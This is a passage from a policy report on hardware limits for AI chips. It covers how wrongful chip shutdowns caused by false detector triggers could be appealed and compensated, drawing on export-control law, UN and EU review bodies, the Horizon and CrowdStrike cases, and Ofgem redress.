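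Attesting dozens of chips and switches as one system remains difficult, and Nvidia speakers at CC Summit (2026) listed it among their challenges in June. In October, the cloud provider CoreWeave announced that it intended to offer the protection on Rubin servers, starting with selected machines. On 21 October, Nvidia also announced a version for dedicated servers at outside cloud providers, according to 界面新闻's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026).

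A scan that needs up to eight chips can therefore run inside a sealed area today. A forecast across 1,000 chips would need 125 eight-chip servers or 14 of the new racks. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested a single server with eight B200s and did not measure traffic between servers. They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, and they did not test security. The sealed area reduced speed by about 1–3% for running finished models when the software was well configured, and by 10–13% for training, where encrypted communication caused the entire loss. The slowdown for a simulation whose chips constantly exchange data would probably be closer to the training figure.

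Sealing its daily work would also leave an operator with less evidence to show later. Asad and Grunseid found that Nvidia's tools for tracing a program's activity on the chip turn off in confidential mode to prevent leaks. Nobody can seal a job after it has run, so a flagged job has an attestation only if the operator had turned on confidential mode beforehand.

Petrie and colleagues propose a processor beside each AI chip that could certify a narrow claim, such as that a training run stayed below a limit, without revealing the exact amount of computation used. This would suit an operator that wants to keep the details of its work private, but nobody has built such a processor.

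### Who should have to prove what

Making the operator explain what its chips ran is reasonable, since only the operator knows exactly. But if only the chipmaker or regulator can read the log of what set off the limit, the operator can hardly answer the accusation.

The operator also starts with the odds in its favour. In the earlier example of 100 unlawful jobs among 100,000, only about 3% of alarms were correct. To bring the odds to even, the regulator would need further, independent evidence that was about 31 times as likely to appear if the job was unlawful as if it was lawful. If every flagged operator instead had to prove its innocence, and a fifth of the lawful ones could not because they had lost records or could not share them, about 611 lawful jobs would stay stopped, compared with at most 99 unlawful ones.

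Under a fairer rule, the regulator would first produce the log and show that the detector had been tested on similar programs. The operator would then have to provide its job records and allow a comparison or a confidential rerun. If the regulator or chipmaker could not produce the log, the review panel should treat the trigger as false. If the operator refused every confidential method offered, the panel could count the refusal against it. In tampering cases, however, the operator should explain a broken seal, because it had custody of the chip.

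This requires the chip to keep a trigger log that an operator can use.

| Entry | Why an appeal needs it |
|---|---|
| Time, trigger and response | Identifies the cause of the stop |
| Raw readings from before the trigger | Allows a comparison with declared work |
| Detector version, score and threshold | Reveals whether a change of settings caused the alarm |
| Last licence received and allowance left | Settles whether a renewal arrived |
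| Firmware version and both meter readings | Exposes a faulty meter |

Raw readings take up the most space. At Kimpson's sampling rate, readings of one chip's current would take up about 35 gigabytes a day, but those from the ten minutes before a trigger would take up only 240 megabytes. His 25 features would take up less than two megabytes a day, so a recorder could keep them for months.

The chip should sign the log and give the operator a copy at once, through a channel that works while the arithmetic units are stopped. Nvidia's chips already contain a signing key that software cannot read. The signature would prove which chip made the entry, but not that the reading was correct. Ansari points out that existing activity counters were designed for debugging, and Kimpson and colleagues note that the tamper-resistant monitoring these readings need does not yet exist.

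Regulators will object that publishing a detector's threshold helps cheats stay just below it. This reasonable concern would justify showing the threshold only to the review panel and an expert acting for the operator, but not withholding the raw readings, which record the operator's own work.

### The weather centre's appeal

Suppose the weather centre's 2 a.m. forecast stops after 20 minutes. About once a second, every chip in the simulation calculates its own patch of the atmosphere and then exchanges results with its neighbours. A detector that reads each chip's supply current has misclassified this rhythm as AI training.

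By mid-morning, the trigger log shows a workload alarm and a valid licence. The attestation report and purchase records match the register, which rules out several other causes but doesn't clear the centre of wrongdoing. The job list names the forecasting program, and the regulator received its hash before the run began. This helps, but a dishonest operator could have listed a forecast and used some of the chips for training.

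Over the next week, inspectors record the forecast on several days while checking that nothing else is running. They compare the recordings with the ten minutes of signal in the log. The steady cycle that caused the classifier's error helps identify the forecast. Because Kimpson did not test weather code, the inspectors also record a training run adjusted to the same cycle, to confirm that they can tell the two apart by this comparison.

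The centre had saved the state of its simulation before the stop, so a public research centre with the same model of chip can repeat parts of it. Small rounding differences grow as a weather simulation continues, so the investigators compare short segments. Suppose the results agree and the timings imply that the forecast needs 57 minutes of its usual hour. In the three unexplained minutes, 1,000 chips could perform at most 1.8 × 10^20 operations. Even if the operator hid that much computation in all four daily forecasts for a year, the total would be under 3% of 10^25 operations.

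The panel would have strong grounds to find that the trigger was false. The regulator could then keep the week's recordings as the reference for the centre's chips, so that the detector recognises the next forecast. The inspectors would need to make new recordings whenever the centre substantially changed its program.

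## Who decides the appeal, and how fast

The weather centre's strong evidence would be useless unless somebody had the authority to hear it, and the designs for hardware limits described so far don't appoint anyone. The candidates are the chipmaker's support desk, the regulator, a court, a treaty body and a review panel independent of whoever imposed the limit. The choice affects the speed of the decision as well as its fairness. The weather centre runs its global model four times a day, so a 30-day wait for a ruling would span 120 forecasts.

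### Five possible deciders

The ratings below are judgements, since nobody has yet decided an appeal of this kind.

| Decider | Likely speed | Technical skill | Independence | Power to restore a chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker's support desk | Minutes to days | High on hardware faults | Weak, because it may be judging its own product | Can repair or replace a chip, but can't sign a regulator's licence |
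| Regulator that set the limit | Days to months | Depends on its staff | Weak, because it reviews its own decision | Full, if it holds the licensing key |
| Court | Weeks to years | Low without expert witnesses | Strong | Can give orders to a regulator in its own country |
| Standing review panel | Days to weeks | High, if engineers sit on it | Strong, if members have fixed terms and a separate budget | Whatever the law or a key of its own allows |
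| Treaty body | Months | Potentially high | Depends on the governments that fund it | Depends on who holds the keys |

The chipmaker's support desk is a sensible place to start, because many false triggers would be ordinary faults. Its engineers could recognise a broken meter from the error code and replace the chip without judging anybody's honesty. The desk is less suitable for disputes about who is allowed to use the chips. Petrie worried that chipmakers would be reluctant to refuse customers, and in an appeal that reluctance would help a smuggler as much as an honest hospital. If the chipmaker's own firmware had caused the stop, the company would instead have a reason to refuse the appeal, since admitting the fault to one customer could bring claims from all the others.

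A regulator can correct its own mistake faster than anyone else because it already has the case records and can unlock the chip. But it has an incentive to be too cautious. If it restores a chip that somebody then uses to build a dangerous system, the public will blame it, whereas few people will hear about a research project that stayed offline needlessly. The same imbalance affects companies that screen customers on a government's behalf. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites the $1.3 billion that the US Treasury fined TD Bank in 2024 for poor customer checks as an example of serious enforcement. If a cloud provider faced fines like that for accepting the wrong customers but no penalty for turning away legitimate ones, it would turn away too many.

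Courts are the most independent option, and they can be quick. In January 2021, the US Defense Department put Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, on a list of companies it linked to China's military. Xiaomi sued on 29 January, and a judge suspended the listing 42 days later after finding the department's evidence weak. That is fast for a court, but too slow when the chips are needed to produce a forecast.

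A chip with a renewal limit needs a licence signed with the right key, so a ruling alone cannot restore it. A British judge could rule for a British hospital, but if an American regulator held the key, the judge could not compel it to sign. A panel therefore needs either its own key, perhaps one that can authorise only a limited amount of work, or a law that requires the key holder to carry out the panel's decisions within hours.

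### What American export law offers now

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, already hears appeals against its own decisions. Under BIS's *Part 756*, the section of the export regulations on appeals, anyone "directly and adversely affected" by an administrative action may ask the Under Secretary in charge of the bureau to reconsider it. The procedure works as follows:

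1. The Under Secretary must receive the appeal within 45 days of the date on the written notice of the action.
2. The appellant supplies a full written argument and may request an informal hearing, which the Under Secretary can refuse. Any hearing normally takes place in Washington.
3. The Under Secretary does not ordinarily accept new material more than 30 days after the filing.
4. The Under Secretary, or another BIS official acting for him or her, decides "within a reasonable time" and gives written reasons. The decision is final.

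The original action stays in force throughout unless the Under Secretary grants a stay.

If BIS ran a licensing scheme for chips, this procedure would fit it badly. It begins with a dated written notice, but a chip that receives no licence produces only an error message. A stay of the original action would not help much either, because it can stop an official from enforcing an order, but a chip with no usage allowance needs someone to sign a new one. The 30-day limit on evidence would be long enough to compare recorded signals, which might take a week, but an operator waiting for a site inspection could miss it.

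Organisations on the Entity List, which need a licence to receive certain American goods, must use a different route. They must send BIS a written request in English, with reasons. After an internal review by BIS, the End-User Review Committee has 30 days to decide. BIS describes the committee as representatives of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and sometimes the Treasury. Its members can add an organisation by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one. Under the committee's rules, an agency that disagrees with the result can take it to a higher committee. The listed organisation cannot, because the decision it receives is final and Part 756 excludes Entity List cases.

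Appeals move much faster when BIS issues a temporary denial order, which can bar a company from dealing in American exports for up to 180 days without a prior hearing. The company can appeal to an administrative law judge, who has ten working days to recommend a decision, and the Under Secretary then has five working days to accept, change or reject it. A wrongful chip shutdown is more like a temporary denial order than a refused export, since the harm begins at once and the operator has had no chance to respond. Operators of stopped chips could get a decision within the same 15 working days, but the rules would have to require it.

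Courts offer companies little help once BIS has decided. The Administrative Procedure Act, under which Xiaomi won, normally lets a court overturn an agency decision that was arbitrary or lacked evidence, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS's export-control functions from it. A company can still argue that BIS plainly exceeded its legal powers, though a federal appeals court in 2009 compared such a claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long shot. Changji Esquel, a textile company that BIS listed in July 2020 over alleged forced labour, made this argument, but in 2022 an appeals court upheld the refusal to suspend its listing.

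Courts can also still hear constitutional claims. In the 2014 case *Ralls*, a Chinese-owned company challenged a presidential order to give up wind-farm projects in Oregon. The appeals court held that the government should have told the company of the decision, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The ruling came almost two years after the order.

An American hospital could probably make a stronger due-process claim than most exporters, since a shutdown would take away the use of machines it already owns. No court has ruled on this. A foreign hospital would have a much weaker claim, because American courts have refused due-process rights to foreign organisations with no property or presence in the United States. It could still appeal under Part 756, which is not limited to Americans.

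Congress could avoid these problems by putting chip licences in a separate statute. Ordinary court review would then apply, unless that statute contained a similar exemption.

### Whether the November 2026 rule adds an appeal

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) does not appear to change the appeal process. It amends ten parts of the export regulations, but not Part 756, which covers appeals. BIS will consider licence applications case by case, so a data centre that is refused a licence could presumably use the existing appeal process.

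The rule's threshold for supplying companies from China and the other restricted places is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that chips in several linked data centres can count towards the total.

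Suppose the company with 5,000 chips rents 1,000 of them to a customer that a register wrongly lists as having a Chinese parent. The company would now seem to be over the threshold. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS can also impose the licence requirement just by telling a party that the risk is unacceptable. The company could appeal with documents showing who owns the customer, but would have to obey the requirement in the meantime.

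Delay might be worse than refusal, because it leaves an operator with no written decision to appeal against. Data centres already providing this service must obtain a licence within 90 days of the rule taking effect, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". An operator still waiting for an answer on that date would have missed the deadline. The rule can't stop the operator's chips, but the same delay could if Congress later tied chip licences to export licences.

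BIS's legal power to issue the rule may be open to challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule appears to expand BIS's powers to cover a service, although BIS had previously told cloud providers that selling computing capacity fell outside its regulations. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it thought it needed one. Courts can still hear this type of argument. Operators can also ask for an appeal procedure without suing, since BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

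### What the treaty proposals provide

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would make licence renewals automatic in normal conditions. The authority could refuse one if a chip had moved to a prohibited country or had links to a banned organisation. Both reasons depend on records that may be wrong. The paper also proposes an expert panel to revise the limits on computing as technology improves, but its account of licensing does not cover mistaken refusals.

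The paper compares its system to taxation, in which a government sets the rates, employers withhold the money and auditors check the returns afterwards. The comparison is fair, but the proposal has no equivalent of the refunds that tax systems pay to people who overpaid, or of the tribunals where people can dispute a bill.

The papers on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) come closer. In these designs, a tamper-resistant enclosure holds the AI chip and a second processor that monitors it and enforces agreed rules. Letting some governments extend expiring rules and building in a baseline of permitted work would protect operators as a group from a political deadlock. The papers don't cover how a single operator could contest a decision about its chips.

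The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that favours halting the development of superhuman AI, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a facility that inspectors monitor. The hospital group's 64 chips are four times that threshold, so an ordinary medical user would come under the agreement's supervision. The draft's dispute procedure is for governments that suspect each other of breaking the agreement or misusing its enforcement powers. Operators cannot appeal themselves, so the hospital group would have to persuade its government to take up the case.

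This leaves an innocent operator in a weak position, because its government might have more important disagreements with the treaty body, or might trade the hospital's complaint for a concession elsewhere. An operator that its own government had wrongly cut off would have nobody to speak for it.

### Two review bodies with a record

The UN Security Council keeps a list of people and organisations that it associates with ISIL and Al-Qaida, and all member states must freeze the assets of those listed. For years, anyone listed by mistake could only ask governments for help. The Council created an independent Ombudsperson in December 2009 to hear appeals directly from those listed, after European courts had begun to strike down their own governments' measures based on the list.

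A listed person can now petition the Ombudsperson directly. The Ombudsperson spends four months collecting information from governments, then two months questioning the petitioner and preparing a report. Either stage can take up to two months longer. The report goes to a committee of all 15 Council members. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the person comes off the list 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all 15 members agree to keep the person on it or one of them sends the case to the Council itself.

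The last rule is the most useful one for chips because it gives an adviser without formal power nearly the final word. Silence or disagreement among the governments favours the petitioner. In the office's first decade, the committee never overrode a recommendation to remove somebody. By the early 2020s the Ombudsperson had completed about 90 cases, and roughly seven in ten had ended in removal.

The Ombudsperson considers whether there is a good reason to list the person today, so somebody who left Al-Qaida long ago can succeed even if the original listing was correct. The 70% figure therefore doesn't mean that 70% of the original listings were mistakes. A chip panel should decide separately whether the original trigger was right and whether there is still a good reason for the restriction. The hospital group might deserve its chips back because it has stopped an unlicensed project, even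 though the trigger was right.

The office's independence has been a persistent weakness. In 2013, the EU's highest court ruled in favour of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, and held that the UN's improved procedure still did not provide effective judicial protection. The UN had removed Kadi from its list the year before, after 11 years. Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, then the Ombudsperson, resigned in 2021 in protest at the lack of institutional independence. He had worked under a consultant's contract, a weak position for someone who may have to overrule governments.

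The EU chose a different model for disputes about social media, which are much more numerous. Under Article 21 of its Digital Services Act, users can take a platform's decision to remove a post or suspend an account to a private dispute body that a national regulator has certified as independent and expert. The body has 90 days to decide, or 180 in very complex cases. Users pay little or nothing, and the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. The platform must take part in good faith but does not have to follow the decision.

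These bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, according to the European Commission, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. One body, Appeals Centre Europe, reported that it ruled against the platform in about three quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions. Many of those were default decisions, made because the platform had not supplied the disputed post. These default decisions are a precedent for ruling against a regulator that can't produce its trigger log.

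| | UN Ombudsperson | Article 21 bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Normal length of a case | About eight months | Up to 90 days |
| Caseload | About 90 cases in just over a decade | More than 1,800 in six months, for three platforms |
| Share decided for the applicant | About 70% | 52% |
| Effect of a decision | Removal follows unless all 15 governments refuse or one sends it to the Council | Not binding |
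| Position during the case | Sanctions continue | The platform's decision usually stands |

The reversal rates cover only decisions that people thought worth disputing, so they are weak evidence of the error rate across all decisions. The Article 21 bodies also have a financial interest in attracting complaints, because users choose the body and platforms pay most of the fees. A chip panel with a fixed budget and no competitors would not have that incentive.

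Neither model could deal with a bad classifier. At the rate of 75 wrongly stopped jobs a day in the earlier example, a single research centre could produce as many appeals in 24 days as all the Article 21 bodies reviewed in those six months. A panel can correct rare errors and discover common ones, but hearing every case would not make a poor detector tolerable.

### A timetable

An appeals process could combine the Ombudsperson's rule about silence with the easy access of the Article 21 bodies and the short deadlines BIS accepts for temporary denial orders. Fifteen working days (21 calendar days) leaves time for the signal comparison and, in most cases, a rerun.

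| Deadline | Who acts | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour after the stop | Chipmaker and licence server staff | Whether an undelivered licence, an outdated record or a broken part explains it |
| 24 hours after the appeal | One panel member on duty | Whether the chips should run while the appeal continues |
| 21 days after the appeal | Three panel members, including an engineer | Whether the trigger was false |
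| 45 days after the appeal | The same members | The same question, where inspectors have to visit the site |
| 30 days after a ruling | The regulator | How to correct the fault for other operators |

Missed deadlines need consequences, or officials will treat the deadlines as targets. If the regulator missed one, the operator's chips should return to full speed until the regulator answered, subject to a limit on the total work. If the panel was late, any temporary permission should continue. The operator would also have to meet deadlines, because an operator doing forbidden work would have a reason to supply documents slowly while its chips kept running.

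The engineer on the panel should not have worked on the detector. Petrie similarly thought outsiders should audit the licensing firmware, because manufacturers might care more about keeping costs down and not disturbing their customers. The panel would need enough members to cover nights and different time zones, but one duty member could cover many operators if false triggers were rare.

### Running the chips during the appeal

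For most operators, the duty member's decision on the first day would matter more than the final ruling. While an appeal is pending, the original action normally stays in force under Part 756, but in German administrative law an objection usually suspends an official order unless the authority has a strong reason to enforce it immediately. Suspending the refusal of a permit does not create a permit, so under German law the applicant has to ask a court for a temporary one. An operator with an expired chip licence is in the same position as that applicant, so the panel would need the power to issue a temporary licence.

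Let *p* be the probability that the trigger was right, *H* the harm if forbidden work continued during the appeal, and *L* the loss to a lawful operator whose chips stayed off. Restoring the chips is the better choice when:

*p* × *H* < (1 − *p*) × *L*

If *p* were 3%, roughly the share of correct alarms in the earlier example, restoration would be better unless the possible harm was more than about 32 times the operator's loss. If inspectors had found a broken seal and *p* was 90%, restoration would be better only if the possible harm was less than a ninth of the loss.

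Nobody can measure *H* precisely, but the number of chips limits how much forbidden computing an operator could do. The table assumes that each chip runs continuously at 10^15 operations a second, and compares the total with the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations.

| Operator | Chips | In 1 day | In 21 days | In 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group | 64 | 0.06% | 1.2% | 5% |
| Weather centre | 1,000 | 0.9% | 18% | 78% |
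| Company | 5,000 | 4% | 91% | 389% |
| Very large AI developer | 100,000 | 86% | 1,814% | 7,776% |

Restoring the chips during an appeal is safer if the decision comes quickly. The weather centre could run for all 21 days and do less than a fifth of the work needed to reach the threshold, but over 90 days it could come close. The company would need conditions on its use of the chips even for 21 days. The duty member might allow it enough computing to run its customers' finished models but require it to keep training paused. A very large developer should probably get only enough time to save its work, unless the regulator agreed to more.

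The table doesn't account for an operator that already has a harmful model, so the duty member should consider the reason for the stop as well as the number of chips. An expired licence or a doubtful location check would justify almost automatic restoration, but a credible report that somebody was running a stolen model would not.

Temporary permission could also improve the evidence. The operator would agree to declare its programs in advance and let inspectors record signals from its chips, so the panel would have a week of supervised recordings by the time it ruled. An operator that refused these conditions could continue its appeal, but without the temporary licence.

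### Standard of proof and secret evidence

The Ombudsperson considers whether the information provides a "reasonable and credible basis" for a listing. That is a lower standard than in a civil court, where the claimant normally has to show that a claim is more likely than not to be true. A low standard would be dangerous for chips if the panel counted a classifier's alarm as a credible basis, because nearly every lawful operator that triggered an alarm would lose its appeal. The regulator should have to show that a breach was more likely than not before a stop could last beyond 21 days. For the first 24 hours, a reasonable suspicion might be enough, because the loss is smaller and nobody has had time to investigate.

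The panel should also not assume that the machine was right. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices, often on evidence from a faulty accounting system called Horizon. From 1999, English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and the defendants had little access to the records that could have provided that evidence. An operator would be in much the same position if only the regulator could read the trigger log.

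Some evidence would be secret. A regulator might have intelligence that a small company was a front for a sanctioned laboratory, and revealing it could expose the source. If a case reaches court, American export rules already let the government show classified material to the judge without the other side seeing it. The Ombudsperson has negotiated access to confidential information with individual governments, which takes time and leaves gaps where a government refuses.

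Britain lets a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, see the secret material and challenge it for the person affected. The advocate generally cannot discuss it with that person afterwards. In 2009, Britain's highest court ruled that people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements, must still learn enough about the allegations to give their lawyers useful instructions. A chip panel could apply the same minimum and pair the lawyer with a cleared engineer. It should seldom need either, because the readings from a flagged chip describe the operator's own work, so secrecy would mostly concern who controls a company.

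### Publishing decisions and correcting the fault

BIS publishes removals from the Entity List in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, but sends its decision on an ordinary appeal to the appellant. The Ombudsperson's full reports are also confidential. Operators of AI chips would need more information than these processes make public. If the weather centre won its appeal, a second centre running the same forecasting program would want to know which version of the detector had failed and why. The panel could publish that without naming the operator or revealing the exact threshold.

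The Horizon case shows the harm done when nobody connects complaints about the same fault. The Post Office told many of the people it accused that nobody else had reported problems, though hundreds were trying to contest the same fault. A civil case by 555 claimants finally established in 2019 that software errors could have caused the missing money, and Parliament overturned the remaining convictions in one act in 2024.

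Aviation has a better arrangement. When the US Federal Aviation Administration finds a dangerous fault likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive, which all their owners must follow. For chips, an appeal ruling would come with a similar order to the regulator. After the weather centre's appeal, the regulator would have to search its trigger logs for other stops by the same detector version on similar signals, restore those chips and tell their operators why. It would then retest the detector on weather programs before letting it stop another chip.

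The panel would also miss errors that nobody appealed. A small laboratory might move its work elsewhere instead of appealing. To find these errors, the panel could investigate a random sample of unchallenged stops each year. If it examined 60 and found no mistakes, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of unchallenged stops were wrong. If 30 of the 60 were mistakes, the detector should send warnings instead of stopping chips until somebody fixed it.

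## Who pays for a wrongful shutdown

A panel that rules for the weather centre can get its chips running again, but the ruling does not compensate the centre for the time they were idle. Under the usual contracts and liability laws, the operator would bear most of that cost, and at least one draft American rule would not change that. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes looser export limits for chips with features such as location checks or revocable operating licences. Its draft rule requires exporters to report tampering but not mistaken shutdowns of lawful chips, and it provides no payment to the owners of those chips.

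### What five idle days cost

The simplest measure of the loss is the price of renting the same chips. In mid-October 2026, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Replacements at short notice can cost more. Nebius, a cloud provider, raised its on-demand price to $4.50 from 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Newer chips cost even more. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put Nvidia's B300 at $10.85 in late November.

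| Operator | Value of five idle days, H100s at $2.74 | Renting replacement H100s at $4.50 | Value of five idle days if the chips were B300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group, 64 chips | $21,000 | $35,000 | $83,000 |
| Weather centre, 1,000 chips | $329,000 | $540,000 | $1.3 million |
| Company, 5,000 chips | $1.6 million | $2.7 million | $6.5 million |

If the chips stayed off for the 21 days a ruling might take, the H100 losses would be about $88,000, $1.4 million and $6.9 million.

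The owner saves little on electricity while the chips are off. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour the saving is at most about 7 cents an hour per chip. Spare capacity matters more. An operator whose chips are normally busy 60% of the time would miss three days' work in a five-day stop, but could catch up in about seven and a half days by using the idle 40%. Paying that operator the full rental value would be too generous unless the work had a deadline.

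Rental value greatly understates the loss when the computing has a deadline. An hour of the weather centre's computing has a rental value of $2,740, but airlines and emergency services may rely on the forecast. The eight chips that the hospital group reserves for urgent scans are worth $22 an hour, which doesn't reflect the harm to a patient whose stroke a doctor recognises too late. Unsaved work is easier to price. If the company saves its training run every hour, a sudden stop destroys half an hour of work on average, worth about $6,850.

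Compensation would therefore need at least two parts, a standard rate for idle chips and a separate claim for losses that the operator can prove. The standard rate should follow a published index. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that H100 rental prices had risen 35% since January, so a rate fixed in January would have been about a quarter too low by then.

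### Where the loss falls by default

Chip warranties normally promise repair or replacement of a defective part but exclude knock-on losses. American law generally allows that exclusion in sales between businesses. A faulty meter would probably count as a defect. A chip that stopped because no licence arrived would be working as designed, so the warranty might not apply.

Operators who rent chips usually have a service agreement that gives them credit against future bills after an outage. A long outage sometimes earns a credit for the whole month's charge, which would be about $126,000 for 64 rented H100s, or six times the value of five idle days. But these agreements usually exclude events outside the provider's control. A provider would argue that a regulator's refusal to sign a licence was such an event, and the hospital group could then get nothing.

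Suing the regulator is harder. Nobody can sue the US government without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act gives that consent for many negligent acts by federal employees, but its discretionary-function exception excludes claims over officials' policy judgements, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". Courts first ask whether the official had a choice, and then whether it was the kind of choice that involves weighing policy aims, such as security against cost. If the answer to both is yes, the claim fails.

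The discretionary function exception would almost certainly cover a regulator's choice of threshold for a classifier, but it might not cover a breach of a binding instruction. In *Berkovitz* (1988), the family of a baby who caught polio from a vaccine alleged that officials had licensed it without first receiving the required test data. The Supreme Court let the claim proceed because officials had no discretion to skip that step. By the same reasoning, a rule requiring the regulator to renew valid licences within 24 hours would strengthen the case of an operator that waited three days. Congress could make some compensation possible just by setting firm deadlines.

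Even then, the operator would have to prove negligence, because the Act does not cover harm that occurs without fault. The claim also depends on state law, and many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, the main kind that idle chips cause.

The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, but courts have been reluctant to apply this to law enforcement. In one case, prosecutors seized about $150,000 worth of medicines from a wholesaler as evidence against one of its customers and kept them until they expired. Nobody accused the wholesaler of a crime, but in 2008 a federal appeals court refused it compensation.

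The European Union must compensate people for damage that its institutions cause through unlawful acts. A claimant has to show a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects individuals, and a direct link between the breach and the loss. Safa Nicu Sepahan, an Iranian engineering company, met that test after the EU wrongly put it on a sanctions list in 2011. The company claimed about €7.7 million, but in 2014 the EU's General Court awarded it €50,000 for harm to its reputation and nothing for lost business, because it had not proved those losses well enough. The EU's highest court upheld the result in 2017.

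An operator whose chips were limited because of a false trigger could have the same trouble recovering its losses. A ruling that the trigger was false would not by itself prove a serious breach, and the operator would need records of the contracts and work it had lost. If a national regulator had imposed the limit, the operator would normally bring its claim in that country's courts, under that country's rules.

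### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights and put its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million, although it saved $50 million on fuel, according to Gizmodo. A chipmaker could stop large numbers of chips in the same way by releasing bad firmware.

CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that its contract capped any liability in the single-digit millions, which would be less than 2% of Delta's figure. Such caps often don't protect a company that was grossly negligent, meaning far more careless than someone who makes an ordinary mistake. Delta sued in October 2024, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge let it try to prove gross negligence (Reuters, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, 2025). The judge cited Delta's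 allegation that a test on a single computer would have exposed the error. CrowdStrike argues that Georgia law bars Delta from recovering economic losses through this kind of claim.

The weather centre could make a similar allegation if a chipmaker had never tested its classifier on a weather program, but the case could take years. When CrowdStrike reported its results for the quarter to 30 April 2026, nearly two years after the outage, the two sides were still gathering evidence.

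Passengers whose flights were delayed have recovered nothing from their lawsuit. A federal judge dismissed it in June 2025, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal on 20 May 2026. The judge relied on a law specific to airlines, so the case is only weak evidence of how patients would fare in a lawsuit against a chipmaker.

The outage has been expensive for CrowdStrike, but customers appear to have received little of the money as cash. *Commitments and Contingencies*, from CrowdStrike's annual report, lists outage expenses, after insurance, of $60.1 million in the financial year to January 2025 and $117.7 million in the next. Another $18.1 million in the following quarter brought the total to about $196 million. The company describes these as legal, professional and other costs. It called its settlement offers to customers "immaterial" and expected insurers to cover them in full. It also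 offered customers packages of extra services.

Customers' own insurance may not pay either. United Airlines' cyber insurer told a federal court that it owed nothing for the CrowdStrike outage because third parties had already compensated the airline in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. A chip operator that seeks compensation from its insurer, its cloud provider and the chipmaker could face the same argument from each.

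### Compensation for wrongly fitted meters

After British energy suppliers forced prepayment meters, which can cut off the supply, on customers in debt, the regulator Ofgem acted without waiting for customers to sue. It set a scale of payments and required suppliers to search their own records and contact everyone affected. Ofgem's *Market compliance review* (2026) gives the final results for more than 150,000 accounts.

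| Failing | Standard payment | Customers | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter fitted or used when it should not have been | £1,000 | 1,925 | £1,629,865 |
| Customer's vulnerability ignored | £500 | 805 | £295,276 |
| Unfair treatment | £250 | 9,933 | £2,680,332 |
| Too little help with debt | £250 | 2,382 | £556,834 |
| Faulty process or records | £40–60 | 30,982 | £1,874,695 |

In all, 46,027 customers were due compensation, and suppliers paid £7,037,003. They also wrote off £13 million of debt, on top of £55 million in earlier hardship payments and debt relief. Because the payments were standard, customers didn't have to prove exactly what they had lost. Standard payments would help operators too, since the Iranian company's case failed largely for lack of proof.

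The scheme was still slow. Suppliers fitted the meters between January 2022 and January 2023, and Ofgem published the final figures in June 2026. Suppliers paid about £295,000 less than the total due at £1,000 for each of the 1,925 wrongful fittings. Some customers had moved or could not be traced, and Ofgem attributes such gaps mainly to untraced customers. The unpaid money goes to a fund for energy projects.

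Suppliers also found more errors as they kept looking. In May 2025, Ofgem estimated in *Suppliers commit to a further £18.6million customer compensation and debt write off* that fewer than 1% of the fittings were wrongful, and it expected suppliers to pay £5.6 million in compensation. The final share was about 1.3%. A scheme for chips should therefore stay open after the first payments, because a regulator may find more false triggers when it searches its logs.

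Ofgem dealt with two large suppliers separately and got much larger sums. British Gas agreed to pay £20 million into the redress fund, write off up to £70 million of debt and compensate customers affected between 2018 and 2021. Ofgem's *OVO Energy* records £7 million for the fund and £3.4 million for some of OVO's most vulnerable customers. According to Ofgem, an outside review in 2018 and an internal audit in 2021 had warned British Gas's managers about some of the failings, but the company took sufficient action only after the investigation began. A chipmaker that knew its detector was misfiring might be just as slow if the errors cost it nothing.

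### Who should pay

| Who pays | Who would probably favour it | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Regulators and chipmakers | It usually cannot prevent the error |
| Chipmaker | Regulators with small budgets | It may not control the rule or the threshold |
| Regulator | Operators and chipmakers | Officials may hesitate to stop real violations |
| Insurer | Large operators that can afford the premiums | Nobody has the data to price the risk |
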